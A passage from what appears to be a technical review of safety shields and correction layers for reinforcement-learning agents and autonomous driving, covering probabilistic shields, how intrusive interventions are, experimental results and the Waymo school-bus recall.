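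A third kind, the constructed shield, starts out strict and adds choices one at a time from a log of past behaviour, keeping each only if the worst total risk stays within the limit. In the left-right example, it would allow whichever failing action came first in the log. These shields were much more permissive than the pessimistic ones and just as safe, but they can need very large logs. A version that learns during operation blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it in the next run, because changing the shield during a run would break the guarantee.

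Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by requiring more information from the agent. Along with each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, meaning the probability of failure still allowed from that state. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, doesn't exceed the current budget. In the left-right example, the agent could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, and the shield would then allow the failing action only on the left. Existing driving models don't output such budgets, so developers would have to train a model that does before they could use this method.

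### Probabilities learned from tests

The braking example assumed a 10% failure rate. Engineers would have to estimate the real rate from tests, and a shield that relies on a wrong estimate can exceed its limit. If the true rate is 10%, ten tests have a 35% chance of producing no failures. A shield based on that result would be computed as if the brakes never fail, and it would let the car hold its speed.

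Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate an interval that probably contains the true value and build the shield for the worst value inside it. The next table applies their type of interval, at 95% confidence, to the car 4 cells from the line at speed 2. In each row, one in ten braking tests has failed.

| Braking tests | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Worst-case risk if the car brakes at once |
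|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 44.5% | 27% |
| 100 | 10 | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.0% | 1.6% |

With ten tests, even braking does not meet the 5% limit. With 100 tests, braking meets it, though the estimated risk is still more than three times the true risk. A full model contains many unknown probabilities, so each interval must be wider than these for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence.

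The group's method builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025), which guaranteed safety during training and use when the relevant probabilities are known. In the new experiments, agents played simple games such as Pacman, and the researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. When samples were few, agents with shields built on single estimates earned high rewards but often broke the safety limit. Agents with robust shields kept to the limit, though they earned less until the number of samples grew. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit.

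Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments are a rough check and the guarantee depends on the proof. The proof needs an assumption about events that never occurred in the samples, because no number of tests can show that an event is impossible. The researchers assume either that they know which events are possible or that every possible event has at least a certain probability, and neither assumption is easy to justify for city traffic.

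### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterwards, by overriding a forbidden choice. In the stop-line example, the first kind lists "hold" and "brake". If the agent picks "accelerate", the second kind replaces it with one of those two.

A shield that offers a list of allowed actions leaves the final choice to the agent, which can compare those actions using what it has learned about comfort or progress. This works only if the learning algorithm accepts such a list. Several common algorithms have versions that do, but a finished driving model that outputs a single trajectory has no way to use one.

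Overriding works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But it requires a rule for choosing which allowed action replaces the forbidden one. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. The last option should change the agent's behaviour least. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the agent ranks actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

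Overriding the agent also complicates learning. Suppose the agent picks "accelerate", the shield substitutes "hold" and the car earns a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the agent. One is to punish "accelerate", which teaches the agent to avoid it without the car ever crossing the line. The other is to give "accelerate" the reward that "hold" earned. The agent may then learn to accelerate towards a stop line, which does no harm while the shield overrides that choice. Both methods still need the shield after training, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will never pick a forbidden action.

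*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out, so that the agent learns what that action leads to. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the version that ranked three actions and was not punished when the shield corrected it found the best route.

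### Shielding during training

In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones. One agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block, with a shield that prevented it from hitting walls. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and improved more quickly than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, shielding prevented violations but did not affect performance.

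A shield can speed up learning because the agent no longer spends time on actions that end in failure. It can also slow learning down, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, because visits to unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

The strictness of the shield also affects performance. In one of the article's demonstrations, a drone delivered packages between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. With shields that allowed a collision risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards than with no shield. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way round the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

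Developers can also train the agent without a shield and add one afterwards. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two approaches on several control problems, including cruise control. An agent that trains with the shield learns a nearly optimal strategy within the shield's limits. An agent that trains without one may learn a strategy that conflicts with the shield, so later corrections can do more damage. (The paper calls these approaches pre-shielding and post-shielding, terms that other researchers use for acting before or after the agent's choice.)

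In the stop-line example, an agent trained without a shield might have learned to approach at full speed and count on a gap in the traffic beyond the line. A shield added later would keep braking it during this approach, leaving it in situations it never met in training. An agent trained with the shield would have learned to approach at a speed that worked whether or not there was a gap. Many driving models learn mainly by imitating recorded human driving, so their shields would usually be added after training.

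### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only while the real environment behaves like the model. Suppose a shield is computed from a model in which the brakes never fail. It classifies a car at speed 3, 3 cells from the line, as safe. If the brakes then fail once, the car reaches the line still at speed 3 and can no longer avoid crossing it. Shields, like monitors, can also receive wrong information from faulty perception.

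The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues construct has to work only in environments that match the model, so the program that solves the game counts any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the system. If the environment does behave that way, the shield then treats every action as allowed, which means it stops protecting the system when the model turns out to be wrong. A developer could instead have the shield hand control to a fallback, but the original guarantee would not cover what happens next.

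In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) try to correct the specification while the system is running. They write the assumptions about the environment as explicit formulas and check them at every step. If one fails, a program weakens it just enough to fit what happened, then tests whether a shield for the original rules is still possible. If not, it weakens the rules as well and computes a new shield.

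One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules. The repair changes the first rule so that the pump has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

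The researchers trained agents while the assumption held and then tested them in a mine where it sometimes failed. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Version | Success rate in the test | Average reward | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | −672 | None |
| Agent with a fixed shield | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Agent with a self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | Not applicable |

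The self-repairing shield satisfied the rules with little loss of reward, and it overrode the agent about half as often as the fixed shield did. The fixed controller also satisfied the rules, but it couldn't learn to pump at better times.

Georgescu and colleagues ran a similar test in Seaquest. Once the submarine's oxygen fell to a certain level, it ran out twice as fast as the model assumed. Agents with a shield based on the old model failed almost every time. The self-repairing shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test, but the agent's average reward fell from 225 in training to 59. An agent whose shield had the correct model from the start earned 76.

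However, "success" in these tests means satisfying the repaired rules, so the agent still scores 100% when water and methane occur together, even though the pump stays off and the mine may flood. That is a sensible priority for a mine, but a car that weakened a traffic rule by itself would be making a legal decision. The repairs are at least readable formulas, so a developer could approve likely ones in advance.

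The method also pauses normal operation while it computes the repair. This is acceptable for a pump, but a moving car would need a fallback in the meantime, such as a stopping plan that another program has already verified. Because the repair begins only after an assumption has failed, it may come too late to prevent the first violation.

### Safety without progress

The stop-line shield always allows "hold" at speed 0, so an agent could stay 4 cells from the line forever without breaking the rule. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite recording can prove that a car crossed a line, but it can't prove that the car will never arrive, because the car might still set off after the recording ends.

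This makes liveness hard to enforce. Whenever a shield intervenes to make a waiting car go, the car might have been about to go by itself. A shield can, however, keep the goal reachable, for example by stopping a drone from using so much battery that it could no longer get to its destination. Georgescu and colleagues' shield works this way, and they state that it keeps liveness achievable without enforcing it.

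Adding a deadline turns a progress requirement into a safety property, because a finite recording can show that the car missed the deadline. Suppose the car is stopped 4 cells from the stop line and must reach it within ten steps. The fastest safe approach takes three steps: accelerate to speed 1, accelerate to speed 2, then brake to speed 1, which covers 1 + 2 + 1 cells. The shield can therefore let the car stand still for up to seven steps. If the agent waits that long, the shield then allows only the action this sequence requires at each step.

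A guarantee of progress also requires assumptions about the environment. For the mine, Georgescu and colleagues added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually. No shield could guarantee this without a further assumption, because the pump can't run while methane is present and the methane might never go away. They had to assume that the mine would repeatedly be free of methane for two steps in a row. A shield that guarantees a car will eventually turn left across traffic needs a similar assumption, that a large enough gap will come. On a busy road at rush hour, that gap may take longer to come than a passenger would accept.

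### Size, and tools for building shields

With distances from 0 to 29 and speeds from 0 to 4, the stop-line example has 150 states. If every other car on the road also has 150 possible states, each one multiplies the total by 150. The automated car and three others have about 500 million combined states, and adding a fourth raises this to 76 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. A deadline, or a rule such as "stand still for three seconds", multiplies the number of states again.

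Much of the skill in building a shield is in deciding what to leave out of the model. The model needs the speed of a vehicle ahead because it affects safety, but can omit the vehicle's colour and the passenger's destination, which don't. The only input to the shield for Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated car was which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

Real cars also move continuously, not from cell to cell. If a cell covers several metres, the shield has to treat the car as if it were at the end nearer the line, so the car brakes too early. Smaller cells reduce this error but increase the number of states. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that robots need specifications over continuous states and actions, and design shields for that setting.

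Shields have also been awkward to use. Pranger and Könighofer's earlier tool, Tempest, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to connect to their own learning software. Their new Python library, TempestPy, builds a shield from a model, a safety property and a risk limit in a few lines of code. It computes the risk of every action once and stores the results, so developers can try a different limit without repeating the calculation.

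They also provide a set of small grid worlds with automatically generated models. In one, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Shielded agents with a risk limit of 1% or 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but fell into the lava throughout training. In another grid world, the shield was designed for the worst moves an opponent could make. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught.

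The software generates each model from the grid world itself, so the model is certain to match it. Nobody can generate a model of a city street this way, and Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a "formidable challenge". TempestPy must also list every state, which limits it to small problems for now.

A finished shield can be hard to inspect because it may be a table with millions of entries. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates decision trees that show why the shield allows some actions in a situation and blocks others. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields. For the car 4 cells from the line at speed 2, such a tree might only need to check whether the action leaves enough room to stop.

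## Measuring how intrusive a correction is

Many of the methods described so far aim to interfere as little as possible, but researchers measure interference in three ways. M4PC aims for the smallest change to the output by choosing the nearest permitted command, and REDriver does so through the ratio that Sun and colleagues set. Lin and colleagues start their repair as late as possible. The least restrictive shield forbids the fewest safe actions.

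### Three meanings of "minimal"

These aims can lead to different interventions. In the first stop-line example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 24 metres from the line, and its planned braking of 2 m/s² would stop it one metre past the line. Suppose a layer can change the braking once a second, up to a limit of 6 m/s².

| Aim | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Smallest change across the whole plan | Brake at 2.08 m/s² from the start |
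| Latest change | Keep the plan for 3 seconds, then brake at 2.67 m/s² |
| Fewest safe actions forbidden | If the car has followed its plan so far, allow any braking in the first two seconds, at least 0.7 m/s² in the third and at least 2.42 m/s² in the fourth |

The smallest change alters every command, including the first three, which were still safe because the car could have braked harder later. The change that starts latest leaves those three alone, but its adjustment to the braking is eight times as large. It also allows only one ending, although many others would have stopped the car in time.

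The shield leaves that choice open. A layer that always takes the safe command closest to the planned one, like the guard for end-to-end driving models in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), would keep the planned braking of 2 m/s² for three seconds and then choose 2.42 m/s². One second later the car would be 0.2 metres from the line at 1.6 m/s. Only full braking would then stop it in time, so the rule that forbids the fewest commands can lead to the hardest braking.

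### The measures and an invented log

The following measures compare the base controller's output with the corrected one. An episode is an unbroken run of changed cycles.

```
change rate             =  changed cycles / all cycles
episode length          =  cycles in the episode · cycle time
displacement            =  average distance between matching waypoints
change in acceleration  =  |corrected acceleration − original acceleration|
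change in jerk          =  |corrected jerk| − |original jerk|
unnecessary share       =  unnecessary episodes / all episodes
change in progress      =  (distance with layer − distance without) / distance without
```

Matching waypoints are those for the same moment in the two plans. Jerk is the change in acceleration from one cycle to the next, divided by the cycle time.

Suppose a log covers ten minutes of driving at ten plans a second, or 6,000 cycles. The layer changed the plan in 120 of those cycles, over 8 episodes, and the mean displacement in the changed cycles was 1.5 metres. The change rate is 2%, and the displacement averaged over all cycles is 120 × 1.5 / 6,000, or 0.03 metres. Seven of the episodes lasted half a second each, and the eighth lasted 8.5 seconds. This log and the other values in the table are invented.

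| Measure | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Change rate | 2% | The size of the changes |
| Number of episodes | 8 | One episode was 17 times as long as the others |
| Mean episode length | 1.5 s | No episode lasted close to 1.5 seconds |
| Mean displacement, changed cycles | 1.5 m | Whether the plan moved back along the lane or sideways into the next one |
| Mean displacement, all cycles | 0.03 m | 5,880 of the values are zero |
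| Mean change in acceleration, changed cycles | 0.6 m/s² | Whether one episode involved an emergency stop |
| Largest increase in jerk | 40 m/s³ | Whether the hard braking lasted a tenth of a second or several seconds |
| Unnecessary share | 3 of 8 | If the long episode is one of the three, they contain 95 of the 120 changed cycles |
| Change in progress | −1.7% | Whether the car lost 100 metres in one stop or a little at a time |

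The average over all cycles is the most misleading figure, because 3 centimetres seems negligible. It also depends on the route. Another ten minutes on an empty road, with no interventions, would halve both this average and the change rate, even though the layer would be the same. The 7.9% of driving time for which SafetyNet's fallback was in control also depends on the route.

A filter can have a high change rate but a small effect. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tested a safety filter on a system that assists a human pilot. When the assistance was faulty, the filter was active 67% to 100% of the time, yet the tracking error stayed within 14% of the pilot's unassisted error. Without the filter, the same faults raised the error by 8% to 77%.

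The change rate also depends on the driver. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to leave a permitted corridor. The filter intervened 99% of the time near the edge of the safe region and 15% in the safest tenth of states. A careful driver would have produced a much lower overall rate with the same filter.

The severity of a correction needs its own measure. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) counts interventions by level, and reports that one change to its safety layer replaced many emergency stops with throttle releases. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* combines the changes to steering and throttle into one distance, but that distance depends on the weight given to each.

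People in the car may judge an intervention by how it feels. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared two filters in a motorsport study and measured jerk only while a filter was intervening. Drivers rated the rougher filter as significantly less predictable than driving with no filter.

### A repairer that learns to make small changes

In *ADReFT*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a network to prevent collisions while changing the driving system's commands as little as possible. Its inputs are the positions, headings and sizes of nearby road users and the points of the planned trajectory. One part of the network scores how dangerous the situation is, given the system's command. Another part picks one of ten throttle and brake values, from 0.8 (strong acceleration) to −1.0 (full braking). The new value replaces the original only if the danger score exceeds a threshold and the new value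 is more cautious. ADReFT can therefore slow the car more than planned, but it cannot steer it or speed it up.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns from simulated test drives. A program labels a moment as dangerous if it falls within three seconds before a collision or if another road user is less than a metre away. The network learns to recognise these moments and brake fully, which makes it too cautious. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts only the choice of throttle or brake value. The reward at each step is:

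```
(1 − danger score) · (1 − 0.5 · |original command − new command|)
```

The network loses 10 points for a violation such as a collision. If the danger score is 0.2 and the original command is 0.6, full braking earns 0.16 and releasing the throttle to 0 earns 0.56. The network therefore learns to brake fully only when a gentler response would risk a collision.

Cheng and colleagues measure intensity as the difference between the original and new commands, on a scale from 0 to 2, where changing full throttle to full braking scores 2. They tested ADReFT in CARLA on Roach, an end-to-end driving network, and on Pylot, both with perfect perception. For each system, they selected 200 runs that had ended in a collision and 200 that had not, covering turns, crossings, motorway exits and merges.

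The comparison used three baselines. Random applies random repairs at random moments. RuleRepair acts when the time to a collision becomes too short. ModelRepair brakes hard when the scene looks unlike normal driving.

| System and repairer | Collisions prevented | Safe runs made unsafe | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach, Random | 27.0% | 6.5% | 0.78 |
| Roach, RuleRepair | 58.0% | 3.0% | 1.11 |
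| Roach, ModelRepair | 56.5% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Roach, ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Pylot, Random | 16.5% | 2.5% | 1.20 |
| Pylot, RuleRepair | 42.0% | 1.5% | 0.91 |
| Pylot, ModelRepair | 34.5% | 4.5% | 1.69 |
| Pylot, ADReFT | 78.5% | 2.5% | 0.72 |

ADReFT prevented far more collisions than any baseline, but it also made 11 of Roach's 200 safe runs unsafe. Cheng and colleagues subtract the percentage of safe runs made unsafe from the percentage of collisions prevented, and report improvements of 85% for Roach and 76% for Pylot. This treats crashes and safe runs as equally common. At the rates in the table, ADReFT would cause more crashes on Roach than it prevented if fewer than 5.7% of runs would otherwise crash. The safe runs came from tools that search for failures, so ADReFT would probably do less harm in ordinary traffic, but the tests didn't measure how much less.

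The intensity figures presumably cover only the commands that a repairer changed, because ModelRepair brakes hard whenever it acts, and a car that did so in every cycle would hardly move. The measure therefore doesn't show how often a repairer intervened, although Cheng and colleagues interpret ADReFT's low score as "fewer interventions". Random scored almost the same as ADReFT on Roach but prevented less than a third as many collisions. A version of ADReFT trained only by reinforcement learning had an intensity of 0.19 on Roach but prevented just 36.5% of the collisions.

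On Roach, the second training stage cut the share of safe runs made unsafe from 12.0% to 5.5% and lowered the intensity from 0.98 to 0.77. On Pylot, the intensity also fell, but the share of safe runs made unsafe rose from zero to 2.5%.

ADReFT gives no formal guarantee, because a trained network produces both the danger score and the response. In the tests, the score missed about a fifth of the moments labelled dangerous, and there is no proof that the chosen braking will be enough when it does detect danger. A developer who needs a guarantee would have to add a sound check after ADReFT. There is time for one, since ADReFT takes only 3.4 milliseconds per scene.

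Nearly half of ADReFT's alarms came at moments labelled safe. Some of these alarms may still have been necessary, because even a moment four seconds before a crash is labelled safe if no other road user is within a metre.

### Finding unnecessary interventions

A more direct test is to rerun the same scene without the layer. If the car still obeys the rule, the intervention was unnecessary.

Guan and Li (2026) report results that allow this comparison in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. They add a layer that uses a second network to correct a trained planner's trajectories, leaving the planner itself unchanged. A third network estimates whether the planner would stay safe from the current state without corrections, and a fourth estimates whether corrections could return the car to a state from which the planner would stay safe. Corrections start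 when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. They stop when the first rises above 0.9.

The original planner collided or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 simulated urban scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives.

| Result | Planner safe alone (1,464) | Planner unsafe alone (244) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with an intervention | 5.81% | 82.79% |
| Share of time corrected | 1.19% | 39.36% |
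| Safe with the layer | 1,451 | 117 |

Guan and Li present the 5.81% as evidence that interventions are infrequent when the planner is already safe. That is about 85 scenarios with an intervention, compared with about 202 in the unsafe group, so roughly 30% of the scenarios with an intervention would have ended safely without one. If only 1% of scenarios were unsafe, that share would be about 87% with the same layer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which concerns text generation, proves a limit on the share of safe outputs that a filter changes. A similar limit for driving would cap the 5.81%, but not the 30% or the 87%.

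The layer also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe. The total of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a drop of 43%, compared with the 48% given in the paper's abstract. Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe if the estimates are exact and every disturbance leaves the car in a recoverable state. Their tests used estimates from trained networks, so the proof doesn't cover those tests.

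Guan and Li looked more closely at one scene, in which the car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle entered its path from the side. Three brief corrections made the car speed up and pass. Guan and Li then removed the corrections one at a time. Removing either the first or the second caused a crash. The third wasn't needed to avoid a crash, but without it the smallest gap between the vehicles shrank from 53 to 45 centimetres, and many passengers would have wanted the wider gap.

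### When other road users would have reacted

In that scene, the other vehicle followed its recorded path whatever the car did. It stopped to let the car pass and then set off again while the car was still approaching. A real driver might have seen the car coming and waited longer, in which case none of the corrections would have been needed.

Replay can also make a good intervention look harmful. If the layer brakes the car and the vehicle behind keeps following its recorded path, that vehicle may hit the car, even though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

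*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges the same problem in Waymo's simulations of what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. The simulations can show what could have happened, but some of the simulated collisions might not have occurred in reality. Waymo suggests giving probabilities for a range of human responses instead of a single outcome.

An evaluator could simulate road users who react to the car instead of following fixed paths, but the result would then depend on how realistic their reactions are. *BranchDrive* (2026) compares several controllers by running each from the same decision point and recording what follows. The same design could compare a controller with and without its correction layer, and each run could be repeated with cautious and aggressive drivers around the car. An evaluator could also compare only the first second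 or so, before other people have time to react, but many consequences take longer to appear.

Intrusiveness is even harder to measure on real vehicles, because nobody can repeat a drive exactly. In the corridor study, the share of time with an intervention differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives with the same filter setting. Changing the assumed tyre grip from 0.92 to 0.80 shifted that share by only 4 points. Comparing a single drive with the layer to a single drive without it would therefore reveal little about the layer's effect.

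Human takeovers are not a reliable standard either. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that people often intervene too late or unnecessarily. They collected 11,162 recordings in which a driver took over from a learned model. Training the model to imitate the recorded driving raised its success rate in reconstructed scenes from 70.9% to 75.3%. When they replaced some of the driving before a takeover with better responses, the rate reached 81.6%. They created some of the possible responses by shifting the driver's correction earlier. They left other road users' paths unchanged, so they treat the results as proposals for a scoring network to judge, not as physically consistent drives.

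### What corrections do to the base controller

A correction changes where the car is when the base controller next plans. The new situation may be unfamiliar to the controller, as with a shield added after training.

The clearest experiment on this used humanoid robots. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) placed a control barrier function, which acts as a filter, after networks that make a robot follow a set movement. One task was to reach forward past a basketball. With a network trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of ten trials. Its hand kept pushing towards the blocked position while the filter pushed it back. After training designed around the filter, the same network completed all ten.

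A simulation compared several kinds of extra training for this network. The filter was active in every test.

| Extra training | Time in violation | Average correction |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 0.86 rad |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 0.46 rad |
| With the filter and information about the obstacle constraint | 5.0% | 0.25 rad |
| The same, with penalties for needing correction | 1.7% | 0.19 rad |

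Training with the filter alone reduced violations only slightly. Mohnot and colleagues explain that once the filter blocks a movement, reaching a little too far and reaching much too far can produce the same motion and so the same reward. The reward then doesn't train the network to reach less. With a second network, SONIC, the baseline needed no emergency stops either. The new training reduced SONIC's violations on the real robot from 7.6% to 5.2% of the time but more than doubled its tracking error.

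A car is less likely than a humanoid robot to lose its balance, so unfamiliar states may matter less on the road. No one appears to have published a comparable test on a real car with a learned driving model.

A base controller may also keep proposing the plan that the layer has just rejected if the scene hasn't changed and the controller has no input about the rejection. In *AutoAgent0*, a version that could only brake after rejecting a plan intervened 54.2 times per kilometre. Adding recovery manoeuvres cut this to 20.3. In one scene, a filter that adjusted only the car's speed braked for a blockage, and the car stayed there until time ran out. One blocked lane can therefore account for many interventions, and counting each as a separate hazard would exaggerate how often the controller met danger.

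*Synergistic Simplex* addresses this by sending the safety layer's constraints to the planner. In nuPlan, the planner sometimes received them early enough to change its route without an emergency stop, and 29 of 39 runs succeeded. In a CARLA test with the same type of fault, the planner replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early. The method therefore depends on a planner that can use the constraints, and many learned driving models have no input for them.

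The third problem is rapid switching between the model's commands and the layer's, which engineers call chattering. The model steers towards a limit, the layer pushes it back, the model's next command is safe again, and the cycle repeats. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduced chattering by having a predictive filter minimise its corrections over several future steps instead of only the next one. They tested it in flights of 497 time steps on a small drone whose controller kept directing it past a position limit.

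| Filter | Steps corrected | Total size of corrections | Largest correction | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.6 |
| Next step only | 76 | 2.96 m | 0.46 m | 30.3 |
| Next 5 steps | 175 | 2.51 m | 0.42 m | 13.7 |
| Next 10 steps | 194 | 2.03 m | 0.30 m | 6.2 |

The total correction is the square root of the sum of the squared corrections, and a step counts as corrected if the change is at least 10% of the final command. Of the three filters, the one that corrected the fewest steps gave the roughest flight, so a developer who compared only the share of corrected steps would have chosen the worst one. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, but took about 60% more computing time in simulation. The filter must also predict what the controller will do next, which takes little computation with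 a small network but a lot with a large driving model.

Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a filter's vehicle model may be inaccurate when commands change very quickly, so the system could break a limit the filter was supposed to enforce.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most safety filters are either fully on or fully off, which makes this kind of switching more likely. A simple remedy is to use one threshold for starting a correction and another for ending it. For example, a layer could start braking when the gap to the car ahead falls below 22 metres and continue until it reaches 25, so a change of a few centimetres would not switch it on and off. Guan and Li's layer works like this, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, but it still switched on three times in just over four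 seconds in the scene with the red light.

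## What a compliance guarantee covers and what it costs in driving performance

A compliance guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, the car will obey these rules". The proof doesn't cover the assumptions, so engineers have to justify them separately. A more pessimistic assumption is safer, but the car then has to drive as if the worst case were about to happen.

### What the guarantee depends on

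This caution increases the gap that the following-distance rule requires. With both cars at 20 m/s, the original assumptions gave a safe distance of 22.0 metres. Each row below replaces one of those assumptions with a more cautious one.

| The guarantee depends on | More cautious assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sensing | The gap may be 1 m shorter than measured, and the leader 1 m/s slower | 25.4 m |
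| A true vehicle model | The follower can brake at 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 40.4 m |
| Bounded behaviour by others | The leader may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 27.0 m |
| An answer in time | The response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 36.3 m |
| All four | All of the above | 64 m |

At 64 metres, the car is more than three seconds behind the leader. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. If every car left that much room, a lane could carry about 1,000 cars an hour, compared with 2,700 at 22 metres.

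The guarantee also requires the car to start in a safe state, which matters whenever it joins traffic. A car that takes five seconds to accelerate from the kerb to 10 m/s covers 25 metres, while a car approaching at 10 m/s covers 50. The approaching car must therefore start at least 25 metres further back than the safe following distance. If the controller allows for cars approaching at 15 m/s, this extra distance doubles to 50 metres, and at rush hour a large enough gap might never appear.

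Finally, the rules must be complete and consistent. A rule to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out doesn't cover a bus whose arm is hidden behind a lorry. A rule to stop for any stationary bus with flashing lights would cover it, but would also make the car wait behind city buses with their hazard lights on. If two rules conflict, every plan fails the check and the car stops.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a provably safe vehicle also needs verified perception, because the proof requires observations that are correct within known limits. They warn that an overly conservative check would allow only trivial actions, such as standing at the roadside forever.

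Developers can instead keep the car moving by guaranteeing less. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* uses a laser scanner and an algorithm that is certain to detect any obstacle x metres away that is at least kx + b metres tall. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.2, the layer is certain to detect a one-metre-tall obstacle from 40 metres away, but a half-metre one only from 15. A car that responds within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can then drive at up to 69 km/h if the guarantee covers only obstacles at least one metre tall, but only 39 km/h if it also covers half-metre ones. The guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary. It still holds if they move away from the car, but not if they cross its path.

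### Rules that Waymo's cars broke

Waymo has not published a formal guarantee, but its school-bus recall shows how such assumptions can fail on the road. According to the NHTSA filing, Waymo released the faulty software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the fix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

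The federal road-safety regulator opened its investigation on 17 October after a media report about one such incident, according to Michigan Public (2025). The 12 citations in the filing date from 25 September to 14 November. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The counts differ partly because the filing includes only citations that Waymo linked to this fault.

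Before the fix, the software wrongly put getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus, though both aims were reasonable. The feature for not impeding priority vehicles was older than the faulty release and caused this problem only after the predictions changed. Rules can therefore work in one software release and fail in the next, even if nobody edits them.

The filing also states that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while the cars passed the buses, and that no collisions occurred. A guarantee that covered only collisions would have held. The filing doesn't mention Waymo's validation layer, so it doesn't show whether that layer checked for stopped school buses.

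In the Austin incident of January 2026, a human assistant gave the Waymo car the wrong information. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. According to its preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, four human drivers passed the bus before it did, and another followed it. A more cautious car could have stayed stopped despite the assistant's answer. But if such a car mistook an ordinary parked bus for one with active signals, it would keep waiting and the assistant could not release it.

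### Deceiving the controller and the check together

An attacker could cause a sensing failure deliberately. If the controller and the monitor use the same camera data, one false input, such as a fake green light, can cause errors in both. *Synergistic Simplex* cites research in which changing a single pixel changed a neural network's output, but the paper's guarantee assumes that the sensors work, and the paper leaves corrupted signals to other methods.

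Separate sensors make this kind of attack harder because the attacker has to deceive both consistently. Developers must then decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it stops, an attacker can still stop it by deceiving only one sensor. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of physical attacks that exploit a planner's caution in this way.

### Choosing how strict to be

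Developers can measure how much caution reduces progress by running the same routes at several thresholds and plotting violations against progress. The threshold is the minimum margin, in metres, that a plan needs to pass. The figures in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Violations per 1,000 km | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 40 | 90% |
| 0 m | 12 | 93% |
| 1 m | 5 | 92% |
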